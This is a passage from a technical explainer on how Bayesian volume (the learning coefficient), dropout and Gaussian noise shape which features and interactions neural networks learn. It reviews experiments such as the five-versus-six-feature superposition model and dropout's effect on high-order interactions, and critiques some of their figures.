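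As the tolerance $\varepsilon$ becomes stricter, the disc's area also shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the cross's area shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In general, the volume of settings within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the cross. If the loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards in all $d$ directions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Redundant weights make it smaller. *Math for AI safety* uses the cross to show that a network can have far more near-optimal settings than its number of weights suggests.

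The link to Bayesian inference comes from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who developed what is now singular learning theory. The posterior probability of a region of weight space is proportional to

$$\int_{\text{region}} e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $L_n(w)$ the average loss on them and $\varphi$ the prior. Let $L$ be the lowest loss in the region. Settings whose loss is higher by much more than $1/n$ contribute little, and the volume of the others is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

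$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Watanabe's theorem adds a term in $\log\log n$ and a bounded remainder. The region with the lowest free energy $F$ has the highest posterior probability, and each difference of 1 in $F$ between two regions changes their relative odds by a factor of about 2.7.

If two solutions fit equally well but their learning coefficients ($\lambda$) differ by 1.5, the odds in favour of the lower one are about $n^{1.5}$ to 1, or 32,000 to 1 with 1,000 examples. *Patterning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as what determines which of several equal-loss algorithms the posterior favours. If one solution fits better, its advantage in log odds grows in proportion to $n$, while the complexity penalty grows only with $\log n$, so even a small improvement in fit eventually outweighs the penalty. As with noisy weights, the pressure towards simplicity is strong between solutions that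 can replace each other and weaker against a feature that the task needs.

The objective of a mean-field variational network includes a similar penalty. The KL term for each weight contains $\log(s/\sigma_j)$, which grows as $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ for a weight whose standard deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and stays near zero for a weight that remains as uncertain as the prior. But a mean-field network treats weights as independent, so it cannot capture any freedom that requires several weights to change together.

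### Five features or six

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the free energy formula on a small version of the model that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden neurons and then tries to reproduce them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

$W$ has 12 entries and $b$ has six. Each training example activates one input, chosen at random, at a random strength between 0 and 1. The six columns of $W$ are the feature directions in the two-dimensional hidden layer, and in good solutions they point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon stores all six features, whereas a pentagon drops one.

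| Solution | Squared error on a stored feature | Squared error on the missing feature | Average loss $L$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.016 | 0.333 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | none missing | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Storing the sixth feature roughly triples the error on the other five, because the directions are closer together and interfere more. The average loss still falls, because the pentagon has such a large error whenever the sixth feature is active.

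We can find both learning coefficients by counting the degrees of freedom that affect the loss and halving the total. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the output, so 17 of the 18 degrees of freedom affect the loss, and $\lambda = 17/2$. In the pentagon, the missing feature's three parameters (two direction coordinates and a bias) can also vary within limits, since the bias only has to be negative enough to keep that feature's output at zero. That leaves 14, so $\lambda = 14/2$.

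The missing feature's direction can be nonzero. Chen and colleagues found posterior samples of pentagons with a short sixth column, which they call a "vestigial leg". In those networks the hidden layer still responds to the sixth feature, but this response doesn't affect the output. A method that looks for features in the hidden layer might therefore find one that the network no longer uses.

To predict when the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon, Chen and colleagues set the two free energies equal. They also include a constant for the prior, a standard Gaussian on every weight and bias. This constant is half the sum of the squared weights and biases, which is 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon. The condition is then

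$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n + 2.7535$$

The left side is the total error that the sixth feature removes, and the right side is the penalty for storing it. The two are equal at about $n = 601$. At that point, a little over a fifth of the right side comes from the prior favouring small weights, an effect that an L2 penalty would also supply, and the rest comes from volume. The same constants give the following odds between the two solutions.

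| Training examples | Error saved by the sixth feature | Cost of storing it | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.2 | 11.3 | about 170 to 1 for the pentagon |
| 600 | 12.3 | 12.3 | about even |
| 900 | 18.5 | 13.0 | about 250 to 1 for the hexagon |

Chen and colleagues then sampled from the posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk meant to visit each region of weight space in proportion to its probability. They used ten datasets of each size and grouped the samples by the number of corners in the shape they formed. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction.

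The close match may be partly luck. The figure of 601 uses the whole squared error as the loss, but the paper's probability model for the sampler uses only half of it. With half, the equation gives about 1,320 examples. Either the sampler used the whole squared error, or other inaccuracies in the formula made up the difference. The constant is also rough, because it covers only the prior, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms are not well understood. An error of 1 in the constant would move the crossing by about 55 examples. The experiment is better evidence that the posterior switches from five features to six as data accumulate than it is for the exact number of examples at which this happens.

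Even for this network, sampling the posterior was difficult. With fewer than about 400 examples, many samples were too far from any known solution to be classified reliably. In a run with 4,000 examples, most chains hardly left the solution they started in. Researchers can therefore approach exact inference only in very small networks.

Under this account, whether a network represents a feature depends on how much the feature reduces the total error on the training set, so a feature that is missing when data are scarce returns when they are plentiful. If the sixth feature reduced the error per example by only a tenth as much, for instance because it was rarer, the crossing would move to about 7,900 examples, assuming the other constants stayed the same. A network could therefore lack a rare feature even if its dataset was large enough for all the common ones. Chen and colleagues made all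 six features equally common and equally important, so their experiment doesn't test this.

Bayesian predictions also average over many weight settings. The six features in this model are interchangeable, so unless the training data happen to contain clearly less of one feature, different posterior samples can drop different features. When they do, the averaged prediction may include a weaker version of all six, even though each network in the average stores only five.

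### Ordinary training stops at five

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by ordinary gradient descent on 1,000 examples, a number at which the formula strongly favours the hexagon. Many runs started near a four-cornered solution. Their loss fell in steps, with plateaus at known polygons, and several runs reached a pentagon. Chen and colleagues saw none move from a pentagon to a hexagon, but they think the move may be possible, though very unlikely at any given step.

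Gradient descent probably gets stuck at the pentagon because the loss is flat in some directions there. The pentagon's output for the sixth feature stays at zero, and small changes to that feature's three numbers leave the loss unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow towards developing the feature. The same flatness gives the pentagon more volume in the posterior. In this case, ordinary training omits a feature that exact inference would include, so a missing feature does not necessarily mean the data were scarce.

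In every transition that did occur, the loss fell and the estimated $\lambda$ rose. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ at a trained solution by moving the weights around nearby with noisy gradient steps and recording how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means that many nearby settings are almost as good. The estimates were sometimes negative for the solutions with the most freedom, although the true $\lambda$ cannot be, but they still put the solutions in the right order. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found a similar pattern in an agent that learned to reach a piece of cheese. The agent's estimated $\lambda$ rose as its performance improved in sudden steps.

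*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) reports a change in the opposite direction. In a network with six inputs and two hidden neurons, trained with Adam, the estimated $\lambda$ fell by a factor of 3.3 at the main transition. But the comparison starts from the random weights at step 0, before the network had reached a solution. The local coefficient is defined for a minimum of the loss, so this is only weak evidence against the usual pattern.

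### Low $\lambda$ and short descriptions

A solution with a low $\lambda$ isn't always the one people would call simple. Chen and colleagues describe a variant of the pentagon that always outputs 1/12 for the missing feature, which is its average value, instead of 0. This variant has a $\lambda$ of 8.5, the same as the hexagon's, even though it seems simpler than storing a sixth direction. Both entries in the sixth column have to be exactly zero and the bias exactly 1/12, so all three numbers are fixed again.

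A preference for low $\lambda$ can even favour a longer program. Suppose a computer misreads one of a program's symbols with a small probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an adjustable parameter. If the program reads the symbol once, it gives the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$, and the squared error in that probability is $\varepsilon^2$. The range of $\varepsilon$ that keeps this error below a tolerance $\delta$ is proportional to $\delta^{1/2}$, so the symbol adds 1/2 to $\lambda$. If the program instead reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote, the output is wrong only if at least two readings are wrong. This happens with probability about $3\varepsilon^2$, so the squared error is about $9\varepsilon^4$ and the symbol adds only 1/4. The instructions for the vote make the program longer, but the posterior can favour it if they add less to $\lambda$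 than the vote removes.

When the network itself defines the code, however, $\lambda$ is precisely linked to description length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a sender who first transmits a model and then uses it to encode the data. A solution that occupies a large volume needs less precise weights and therefore a shorter message. They prove that the total message can exceed the length of a code based on the true distribution by as little as $\lambda\log n$ plus smaller terms.

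*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) extends the link to programs in general. The Solomonoff distribution gives a sequence of data a higher probability when more short programs produce it. Troiani and Murfet prove that the corresponding code length is at most $nL+\lambda\log n$, plus smaller terms. A low $\lambda$ therefore guarantees that an efficient code exists, but since this is only an upper bound, there may be a shorter program of some other kind even when $\lambda$ is high.

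Urdshals and colleagues also tested the link on language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher estimated $\lambda$ tended to be harder to compress. For quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This is useful evidence that the estimates are informative in large models, where the true values are unknown.

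Other researchers use related estimates to study the internal structure of language models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) mentions earlier work that tracked how attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, specialise during training. *Math for AI safety* describes a search that found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter model. These studies examine networks produced by ordinary training, so they do not show which features an exact posterior would leave out. *Math for AI safety* also notes that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut.

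### A preference that exists before training

The volume argument also applies to whole functions, without reference to features. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) drew 100 million random weight settings for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons, or roughly 15,000 weights. The network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1, so a list of 128 outputs fully describes its function. There are about $3\times10^{38}$ possible lists. They measured a function's complexity by how well a standard algorithm could compress its list, and found that the probability of drawing a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity increased.

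This preference carries over to the posterior. If the network has to fit every training label exactly, Bayes' rule removes the functions that don't fit and keeps the relative probabilities of the others. The preference for simple functions therefore determines how the network behaves on new inputs.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether the preference for simple functions matters in practice. They used networks with tanh units, in which a wider spread of initial weights weakens the preference, and trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs before testing it on the rest. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the networks usually learned functions simpler than the target. With a standard deviation of 8, they usually learned more complex ones and made many more errors on simple targets. Networks with either standard deviation did poorly when the target was very complex. Networks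 with ReLU units kept nearly the same preference whatever the spread, so a wider prior doesn't always weaken it.

In these experiments, gradient training also produced functions with roughly the probabilities that Bayesian inference predicts. By contrast, gradient descent stayed at the pentagon even when the posterior favoured the hexagon. The difference may be because a network with 15,000 weights and 64 training examples has many more routes to a good solution than a network with 18 adjustable numbers.

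A function that is easy to compress can still depend on a complex interactive concept. For example, if a function outputs 1 only when all seven inputs are 1, its list of outputs has 127 zeros and one 1, so it compresses very well. But with 0 as the baseline, its only Harsanyi interaction is of order 7, the highest possible. The built-in preference for compressible functions could therefore favour the kind of concept that noise in the weights tends to weaken.

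## What does dropout do to the concepts a network learns?

Dropout weakens complex interactive concepts more directly than uncertain weights do. If training hides inputs at random, a concept that needs ten inputs is complete far less often than one that needs a single input. Dropout inside the network instead encourages several neurons to represent the same feature. This can leave room for fewer features, but the lost ones aren't necessarily the complex ones.

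### How often a concept survives

Suppose dropout sets each input to zero independently with probability $p$. A set of $k$ inputs then stays complete with probability $(1-p)^k$. If zero is also the baseline in Harsanyi's formula, the output for any mask is the sum of the effects of the sets still visible. The average output over all masks is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_M[v(x_M)] = \sum_S (1-p)^{|S|}\, I(S)$$

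Without dropout, a network gives the invented review "not very good" log-odds of −0.5 of being positive. A dropout rate of 0.5 halves the effect of "good" but cuts the interaction between "not" and "good" by three quarters, so the average log-odds rise to 0.34 and the review looks positive on average.

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, prove a similar result for a different definition of an interaction. They count only the part of a function's variance across the data that a group of variables explains and no smaller group can. Averaged over masks, an interaction $f_u$ among the variables in $u$ becomes

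$$(1-p)^{|u|} f_u(X_u) + a_u(X_u)$$

where $a_u$ is what remains when some of the variables are zero. This remainder disappears for products such as $X_1X_2X_3$. For a function such as $\sin(X_1)\cos(X_2)$, however, setting $X_2$ to zero leaves $\sin(X_1)$, so dropout partly replaces the interaction with a simpler effect.

The table gives the factor at a dropout rate of 0.5 and the number of possible interactions among 25 inputs.

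| Order $k$ | Factor $(1-p)^k$ | Possible interactions | Factor × number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 300 | 75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 2,300 | 288 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 12,650 | 791 |

The text of the paper gives 12.5% for order 4, but that is the value for order 3. The formula gives 6.25%.

Lengerich and colleagues argue that the shrinking factor effectively cancels the growing number of possible interactions, but the last column shows that the cancellation is only rough. The product of the two rises to about 4,200 at order 8, then falls. Without dropout, the number of possible interactions peaks at 5.2 million, at orders 12 and 13, so dropout removes most of the growth but not all of it. For the product to fall from order 1 onwards, the dropout rate would have to exceed 0.92, or be higher still with more inputs.

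*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that if dropout always removes the same number of inputs, any interaction that needs more variables than remain visible disappears completely, while low-order interactions change only slightly.

### From average outputs to learned concepts

These formulas describe how masking changes the average output of a fixed function. Training differs because the network receives a masked input with the label for the complete input.

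Lengerich and colleagues therefore also analyse the gradient, the slope of the loss that training follows to update the weights. The part of the gradient that comes from an order-$k$ interaction shrinks by the same factor, apart from a remainder that averages to zero. Intuitively, this is because only a fraction $(1-p)^k$ of the training examples keep all $k$ inputs. Dropout thus acts like a lower learning rate for complex concepts. In their measurements, heavy dropout reduced the gradients at the start of training slightly for an order-1 target and severely for an order-4 target.

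A lower learning rate delays a concept but doesn't necessarily prevent the network from learning it. Lengerich and colleagues go further and argue that neither longer training nor more data can overcome the bias from input dropout. This is wrong in at least one case. Suppose the correct output is the product of $k$ independent inputs, each with mean zero. If all of them are visible, the product gives the right answer. If dropout sets any of them to zero, the best guess is zero, which is also what the product gives. A network that computes the full product therefore has the lowest possible expected squared error, so with enough data dropout need not weaken the concept.

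The bias returns with the usual software version of dropout, which Zhang and Xu (2022) describe in *Implicit regularization of dropout*. This version divides the surviving values by $1-p$ during training to keep their average unchanged. If the same network is trained on these enlarged inputs, it learns to scale their product down by $(1-p)^k$. At test time the inputs have their normal size, so the output is too small by that factor.

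Even without rescaling, dropout can cause errors when zero is a legitimate input value, such as the absence of a word, because a dropped input looks the same as a real zero. Suppose the output should be 1 when two words are both present, each word is present half the time, and the dropout rate is 0.5. One in three zeros then hides a word that was present. The predictions with the lowest expected squared error give the pair a strength of 0.44 instead of 1, and give each single word a strength of 0.22. More data would not change these numbers. Here too, simple concepts that predict the output imperfectly partly replace a complex one.

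When dropout applies to a hidden layer, $k$ counts hidden units rather than inputs, so a hidden unit that detects a combination of ten inputs has order 1. Hidden-layer dropout therefore discourages reliance on many units at once, but doesn't necessarily discourage complex combinations of inputs.

### Tests on noise and on real interactions

Lengerich and colleagues tested whether dropout reduces false interactions by training networks on pure noise, using 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and a target unrelated to any of them. The networks had three hidden layers of either 32 or 128 units, or roughly 3,000 or 36,000 weights. They measured interactions by imitating each trained network with decision trees. They first fitted trees that could use only one input, then fitted trees with up to two inputs to the remaining error, and so on. In a check on known functions, this method exaggerated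 high-order effects with only 100 samples but became accurate with more.

In the smaller networks, dropout on either the inputs or the hidden units reduced the false effects and raised the share that came from low orders. In the larger ones, input dropout still worked, but hidden-unit dropout had only a small effect. The theory predicts this difference, but the difference makes the result less important in practice, since large networks usually have much wider layers and apply dropout to hidden units.

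Some evidence comes from larger networks. In *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without dropout. The largest was VGG-19, which has about 144 million weights in its standard form. Dropout weakened the interactions between pairs of hidden units. The paper's proof, which assumes that most contributions have the same sign, predicts that dropout weakens patterns more when they involve more units. But most of the measured interaction strength depended on only a few other units, and dropout weakened that part too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that dropout weakens interactions in general than that it especially weakens complex ones.

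The same researchers linked interactions to overfitting by giving 5% of the training images wrong labels. Once the networks had memorised these labels, the average interaction between parts of the image was 12% to 81% stronger on the mislabelled images than on the others, depending on the dataset. They also tried penalising interactions directly. AlexNet, trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, reached 70.0% accuracy with the best penalty strength, 67.5% with dropout and 66.2% with neither. The penalty had an advantage because they tried several strengths but only one dropout rate.

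If dropout suppresses true interactions as well as false ones, the best dropout rate should be lower when a task contains important interactions. Lengerich and colleagues tested this by modifying 20-NewsGroups, a standard task of sorting documents into 20 categories. They added $k$ random numbers between 0 and 1 to each document and created a 21st category that was correct whenever all $k$ numbers exceeded 0.5. They report that the best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for $k=1$ to 0.25 for $k=2$ and 0.125 for $k=3$.

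The accuracies barely support this trend. For $k=2$ and $k=3$, accuracy stayed between 0.38 and 0.41 at every dropout rate from 0 to 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03. The paper's table marks 0.25, not 0.125, as the best rate for $k=3$. Raising $k$ also shrinks the new category from half of the documents to an eighth, so the three tasks differ in more than the order of the interaction.

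In a second test, the networks predicted demand for New York City's shared bicycles. This task has real interactions of orders 2 and 3, since people's travel depends on combinations such as the hour and the day of the week. The best dropout rate was 0, and networks with high rates did worse on new data. This fits the theory, but the dataset's size could also explain it, since Lengerich and colleagues recommend less dropout for large datasets. A dataset of the same size without interactions would have made a useful comparison.

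They also tracked interactions during training. Networks with little dropout overfitted heavily by learning high-order interactions. Dropout slowed the learning of these interactions, so early stopping had a stronger effect when combined with dropout. Networks with different dropout rates also settled at different levels of interaction.

This experiment is weaker evidence about true interactions than it seems. One target, $\sin(X_0)\cos(X_1)$, is almost entirely an order-1 effect by the paper's own definition, although the paper describes it as purely pairwise. With inputs between −1 and 1, the cosine varies only between 0.54 and 1, so a multiple of $\sin(X_0)$ alone explains about 97% of the variance. The three-way target multiplies this function by $X_2$, so it is almost entirely pairwise.

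Weight decay did not reproduce the effect of dropout. On the pure-noise data, strong decay reduced interactions only modestly, and above a strength of 0.2 the networks learned constant functions. A constant is the right answer when the target is pure noise, but no weight decay setting suppressed high-order interactions as selectively as dropout while leaving the network able to learn. The result comes from very small networks and concerns interactions between inputs rather than internal features.

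### Uncertainty estimates exaggerate doubt about complex concepts

The Bayesian interpretation of dropout suggests estimating a network's uncertainty by leaving dropout on after training, running the network many times with different masks, and measuring how much its predictions vary. This estimate has its own bias against complex concepts.

Suppose a network has learned an order-$k$ concept perfectly. If input dropout stays on at rate $p$, the concept's effect appears in full with probability $q=(1-p)^k$ and otherwise disappears. The effect's standard deviation divided by its mean is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. At a dropout rate of 0.1, this ratio is 33% for an order-1 concept and 72% for an order-4 concept, even though the network has learned both equally well. The square of the ratio is $(1-p)^{-k}-1$, which has the same form as the variance that Ren and colleagues derived for Gaussian input noise,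 with $p/(1-p)$ in place of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$.

Lengerich and colleagues showed this bias by training networks to predict the product of up to four random variables, each 0 or 1, with enough data for every network to learn its task confidently. When they estimated uncertainty with the bootstrap, which compares networks trained on resampled versions of the data, the predictions remained confident regardless of how many variables were multiplied. With dropout, the predictions for a single variable hardly changed, but those for a product of four appeared uncertain.

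The extra spread comes from the masks, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. If a developer discards predictions with high dropout uncertainty, those that rely on well-learned complex concepts may be among the first discarded.

### Why neurons come to share features

To explain what dropout does inside a network, Zhang and Xu worked out the expected loss for a network with one output, squared error and dropout on the last hidden layer. Let $c_{ij}$ be the contribution of hidden neuron $j$ to the output on training example $i$. With the surviving activations rescaled, dropout adds the following penalty to the ordinary loss over $n$ examples:

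$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j c_{ij}^2$$

If one neuron contributes 1 to the output, the inner sum is 1. If four neurons contribute 0.25 each, the output is the same but the inner sum is only 0.25. The sum is smaller because losing one of the four neurons changes the output much less.

The penalty seems to account for much of what dropout does in small networks. Zhang and Xu trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and about 800,000 weights on 1,000 handwritten digits. Its test accuracy was 79% with neither dropout nor the penalty, and over 88% with either one alone.

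They also found that dropout makes neurons more alike. In other networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer, the neurons' input weights started in random directions and stayed close to them when trained without dropout. With dropout, the weights gathered around a few directions, a pattern known as condensation. Training on only two examples at a time also adds noise but did not cause condensation, so not every kind of noise has this effect. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, dropout reduced the number of distinct weight directions in the layers they examined.

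Neurons with the same input direction respond to the same pattern. When many neurons in a wide network align this way, which is called condensation, the network can behave like a much narrower one (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025, *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*). Condensation can therefore make each feature more robust while reducing the number of distinct features in a layer.

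*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the network as a noisy communication channel. If each layer has capacity $C$ and uses no redundancy, a dropout rate of $D$ reduces the information that gets through $N$ layers to about $C(1-D)^N$. With a rate of 0.2 and ten layers, only 11% remains. If the layers use redundant codes that can recover the lost values, about $C(1-D)$ can get through any number of layers, or 80% in this example. A network trained with dropout can therefore preserve more information by spreading each feature over more neurons, although at a rate of 0.2 the redundancy takes up a fifth of the capacity.

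Their main experiment used an image autoencoder based on ResNet-18. They measured how the variance in a layer's activations was divided among its principal components, the independent directions of greatest variation. With more dropout, the variance was concentrated in fewer directions, which they interpret as a sign of redundancy. But they did not count how many neurons represented each feature, and a layer that stored fewer features could produce the same pattern. A separate test provides more direct evidence. In it, a deep network trained with dropout learned to avoid the exponential loss of information from layer to layer.

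### Fewer features in narrow networks

If redundancy uses up capacity, networks trained with dropout should contain fewer features. Bereska and colleagues tested this with a measure based on sparse autoencoders. They add up how strongly each autoencoder feature is active across many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives each feature a share $p_i$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

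$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

If four features are equally active, $F$ is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, $F$ is about 2.6. So $F$ falls when features disappear, but also when a few become more dominant.

The dropout experiment used networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons, or about 270 to 2,200 weights. Each network learned three tasks, each of which was to tell whether a group of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. As Bereska and colleagues raised the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%. It fell more sharply in narrow networks than in wide ones.

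This result is compatible with the finding that dropout spreads features over more neurons. Suppose a layer has room for 64 features when each uses one neuron's worth of capacity. If dropout doubles the capacity each feature uses, the layer has room for only 32. A wide layer with spare capacity can add this redundancy without losing features, but a narrow one can't. Bereska and colleagues propose this explanation.

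Dropout can increase polysemanticity while reducing superposition because it can spread several features redundantly over the same group of neurons. Each neuron in the group then responds to all of those features, even if the layer has fewer features than neurons. But redundancy doesn't have to make neurons polysemantic. In a condensed network, several neurons can be copies that respond to the same single feature.

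The experiment doesn't establish that redundancy caused the loss of features, because accuracy also fell as dropout increased. A network that fails to learn one of the tasks may lack the features for it, whether or not its remaining features are redundant. Comparing networks with equal accuracy would help separate these explanations, as would measuring both the number of features and the number of neurons per feature in the same network.

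The measurement could also contribute to the fall. The autoencoder's penalty on active features had a fixed strength, but its reconstruction error scales with the square of the activations' size. If dropout made the activations smaller, the penalty would become relatively stronger and could suppress features that were still present. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks rather than to count their features literally, but changes in activation size could affect comparisons too.

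Networks trained with dropout may lose their less essential features first. If so, a feature's survival depends on how much it reduces the training loss and how much capacity it needs, not on how many inputs it combines. A group of neurons that detects a complex combination of inputs could then be as likely to survive hidden-layer dropout as a group that detects a simple edge.

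## What does noise do to features, and does it remove the fragile ones?

Gaussian noise disturbs every input slightly, whereas dropout removes some inputs. Training with such noise smooths the function a network computes, weakens concepts that need many inputs at once, and often leaves fewer neurons active at a time. It does not reliably remove fragile features, which respond strongly to a small change chosen to exploit them. Bayesian averaging cancels such responses in a theoretical limit, but has not done so in the networks that researchers have tested most carefully.

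In this section, "concept" means an interactive concept, and "feature" means a direction in a layer. The exception is the established term "non-robust feature", which refers to a pattern in the input.

### Noise as a penalty on steep responses

As Bishop showed, small Gaussian noise on the inputs acts as a penalty on steep responses. For a network with one output $y(x)$, a target $t$ and squared error as its loss, independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each input gives an expected loss of approximately

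$$(y-t)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + \sigma^2\,(y-t)\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The last term is negligible at the minimum. Small noise moves the best output away from the average target by at most order $\sigma^2$, so the term is of order $\sigma^4$. This leaves a penalty of $\sigma^2$ times the squared gradient. The argument assumes the network is flexible enough to reach the average target, so it may fail for a very small network or one that stops training early.

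The penalty rises with the order of a concept. If the output is the product of $k$ inputs that all equal 1, its derivative with respect to each input is the product of the others, also 1. The squared gradient is therefore $k$, and the penalty is $k\sigma^2$. This penalty is the small-noise approximation of the variance formula for uncertain weights, and it greatly understates the effect of strong noise. For ten inputs and $\sigma=0.5$, the penalty is 2.5 but the exact variance is 8.3.

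Order is only one influence on the penalty. The functions below all output 1 when their inputs equal 1.

| Function | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One input, $x_1$ | $\sigma^2$ |
| Average of ten inputs | $0.1\,\sigma^2$ |
| Product of ten inputs | $10\,\sigma^2$ |
| One input used steeply, $4x_1-3$ | $16\,\sigma^2$ |

The average has the lowest penalty because independent noise on ten inputs partly cancels out. The steep function has an order of only 1, but its penalty is higher than that of the product of ten inputs. Noise therefore favours adding up evidence from many inputs over requiring all of them at once, and gentle responses over steep ones.

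In classification, the penalty also depends on confidence. For a yes-or-no classifier with log-odds $a$ and predicted probability $p$, Bishop's result for the usual cross-entropy loss is equivalent to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. So the penalty on a steep concept can be mostly removed if the concept makes the classifier very confident, at least while the noise is small enough for the formula to hold.

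### Noise inside the network

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to noise on the activations of every layer except the last. For half the squared error, the main part of the added loss is

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\sigma_k^2\;\mathbb{E}_x\lVert J_k(x)\rVert^2$$

where $J_k$ contains the slopes of the output with respect to the activations of layer $k$, and layer 0 is the input. The formula repeats Bishop's penalty at each layer.

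This penalises functions that oscillate quickly. The slope of a wave $A\sin(\omega x)$ is $A\omega\cos(\omega x)$, so its average squared slope is $A^2\omega^2/2$. A wave of frequency 50 therefore has 100 times the penalty of a wave of frequency 5 with the same height. Camuto and colleagues tested this by training networks with six layers of 256 units, or roughly 300,000 weights, to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Networks trained with noise learned lower-frequency functions than those trained without it. Networks trained with $R$ instead of noise behaved similarly.

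The penalty is heaviest near the output. Noise from each layer passes through all the later ones, so the slope of a late layer appears in more terms of $R$ than the slope of an early one. The weights did become smaller from layer to layer in the networks trained with noise, but not in those trained without it.

These experiments are good evidence that noise discourages high-frequency functions, which change rapidly, but they do not show how it affects high-order functions, which combine many inputs. A function can have one property without the other. For example, $\sin(50x)$ changes rapidly but depends on one variable, while the product of ten inputs is smooth when the inputs are near 1.

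### Why noisy training leaves fewer neurons active

Noise has effects that the gradient penalty does not explain. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* that networks trained with noisy inputs became sparse, meaning that only a small share of their neurons were active for any one input. Networks trained with the gradient penalty alone did not become sparse. Bricken and colleagues therefore dropped the small-noise approximation and worked out what noise does to a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its total input is negative.

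Their basic network must reconstruct a clean image from a noisy one through a single hidden layer. Let $z$ be a neuron's total input without noise. Input noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ adds to $z$ a random amount with standard deviation $s=\lVert w\rVert\sigma$, where $w$ is the vector of the neuron's input weights. The resulting errors in the neuron's output can be calculated from the Gaussian distribution.

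| Neuron's state | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly off, $z=-2s$ | $0.01s$ | $0.01s^2$ |
| At the threshold, $z=0$ | $0.40s$ | $0.50s^2$ |
| Clearly on, $z=2s$ | $0.01s$ | $0.96s^2$ |

A neuron lets nearly all the noise through when it is on and almost none when it is off. The loss is therefore lower if a neuron stays off unless the reconstruction needs it. This reward for sparsity is the first of the three effects that Bricken and colleagues derive. The second is a reward for a wide activation margin. Near the threshold, ReLU cuts off the negative fluctuations but keeps the positive ones, so the average output is too high. The loss is therefore lower when neurons jump from clearly off to clearly on.

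The third effect favours specialised weights. When two active neurons have the same input weights, the noise moves both in the same direction and their errors add up. Two identical neurons that each supply half of an output pass on as much noise variance as a single neuron that supplies all of it. If their input weights are equally large but at right angles, they pass on half as much. Training can therefore reduce the noise in the output by making neurons respond to different parts of the data.

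Dropout, by contrast, encourages copies. It removes each neuron independently, so a copy often remains when the original is dropped, which helps to explain why dropout made the weights of many neurons align. Input noise reaches all the copies at once, so copying doesn't reduce its effect. Noise added independently to each hidden neuron should act more like dropout, because averaging over $m$ copies divides the noise variance by $m$.

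Together, these effects favour features that vary a lot across the dataset. The simplest example is a linear network that reconstructs its inputs from noisy copies. If the data have variance $v$ in some direction and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best reconstruction multiplies the component in that direction by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$. With a noise variance of 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its strength, while one with variance 0.1 keeps only 9%. A feature can therefore disappear because it varies little, even if it is very informative when it does vary.

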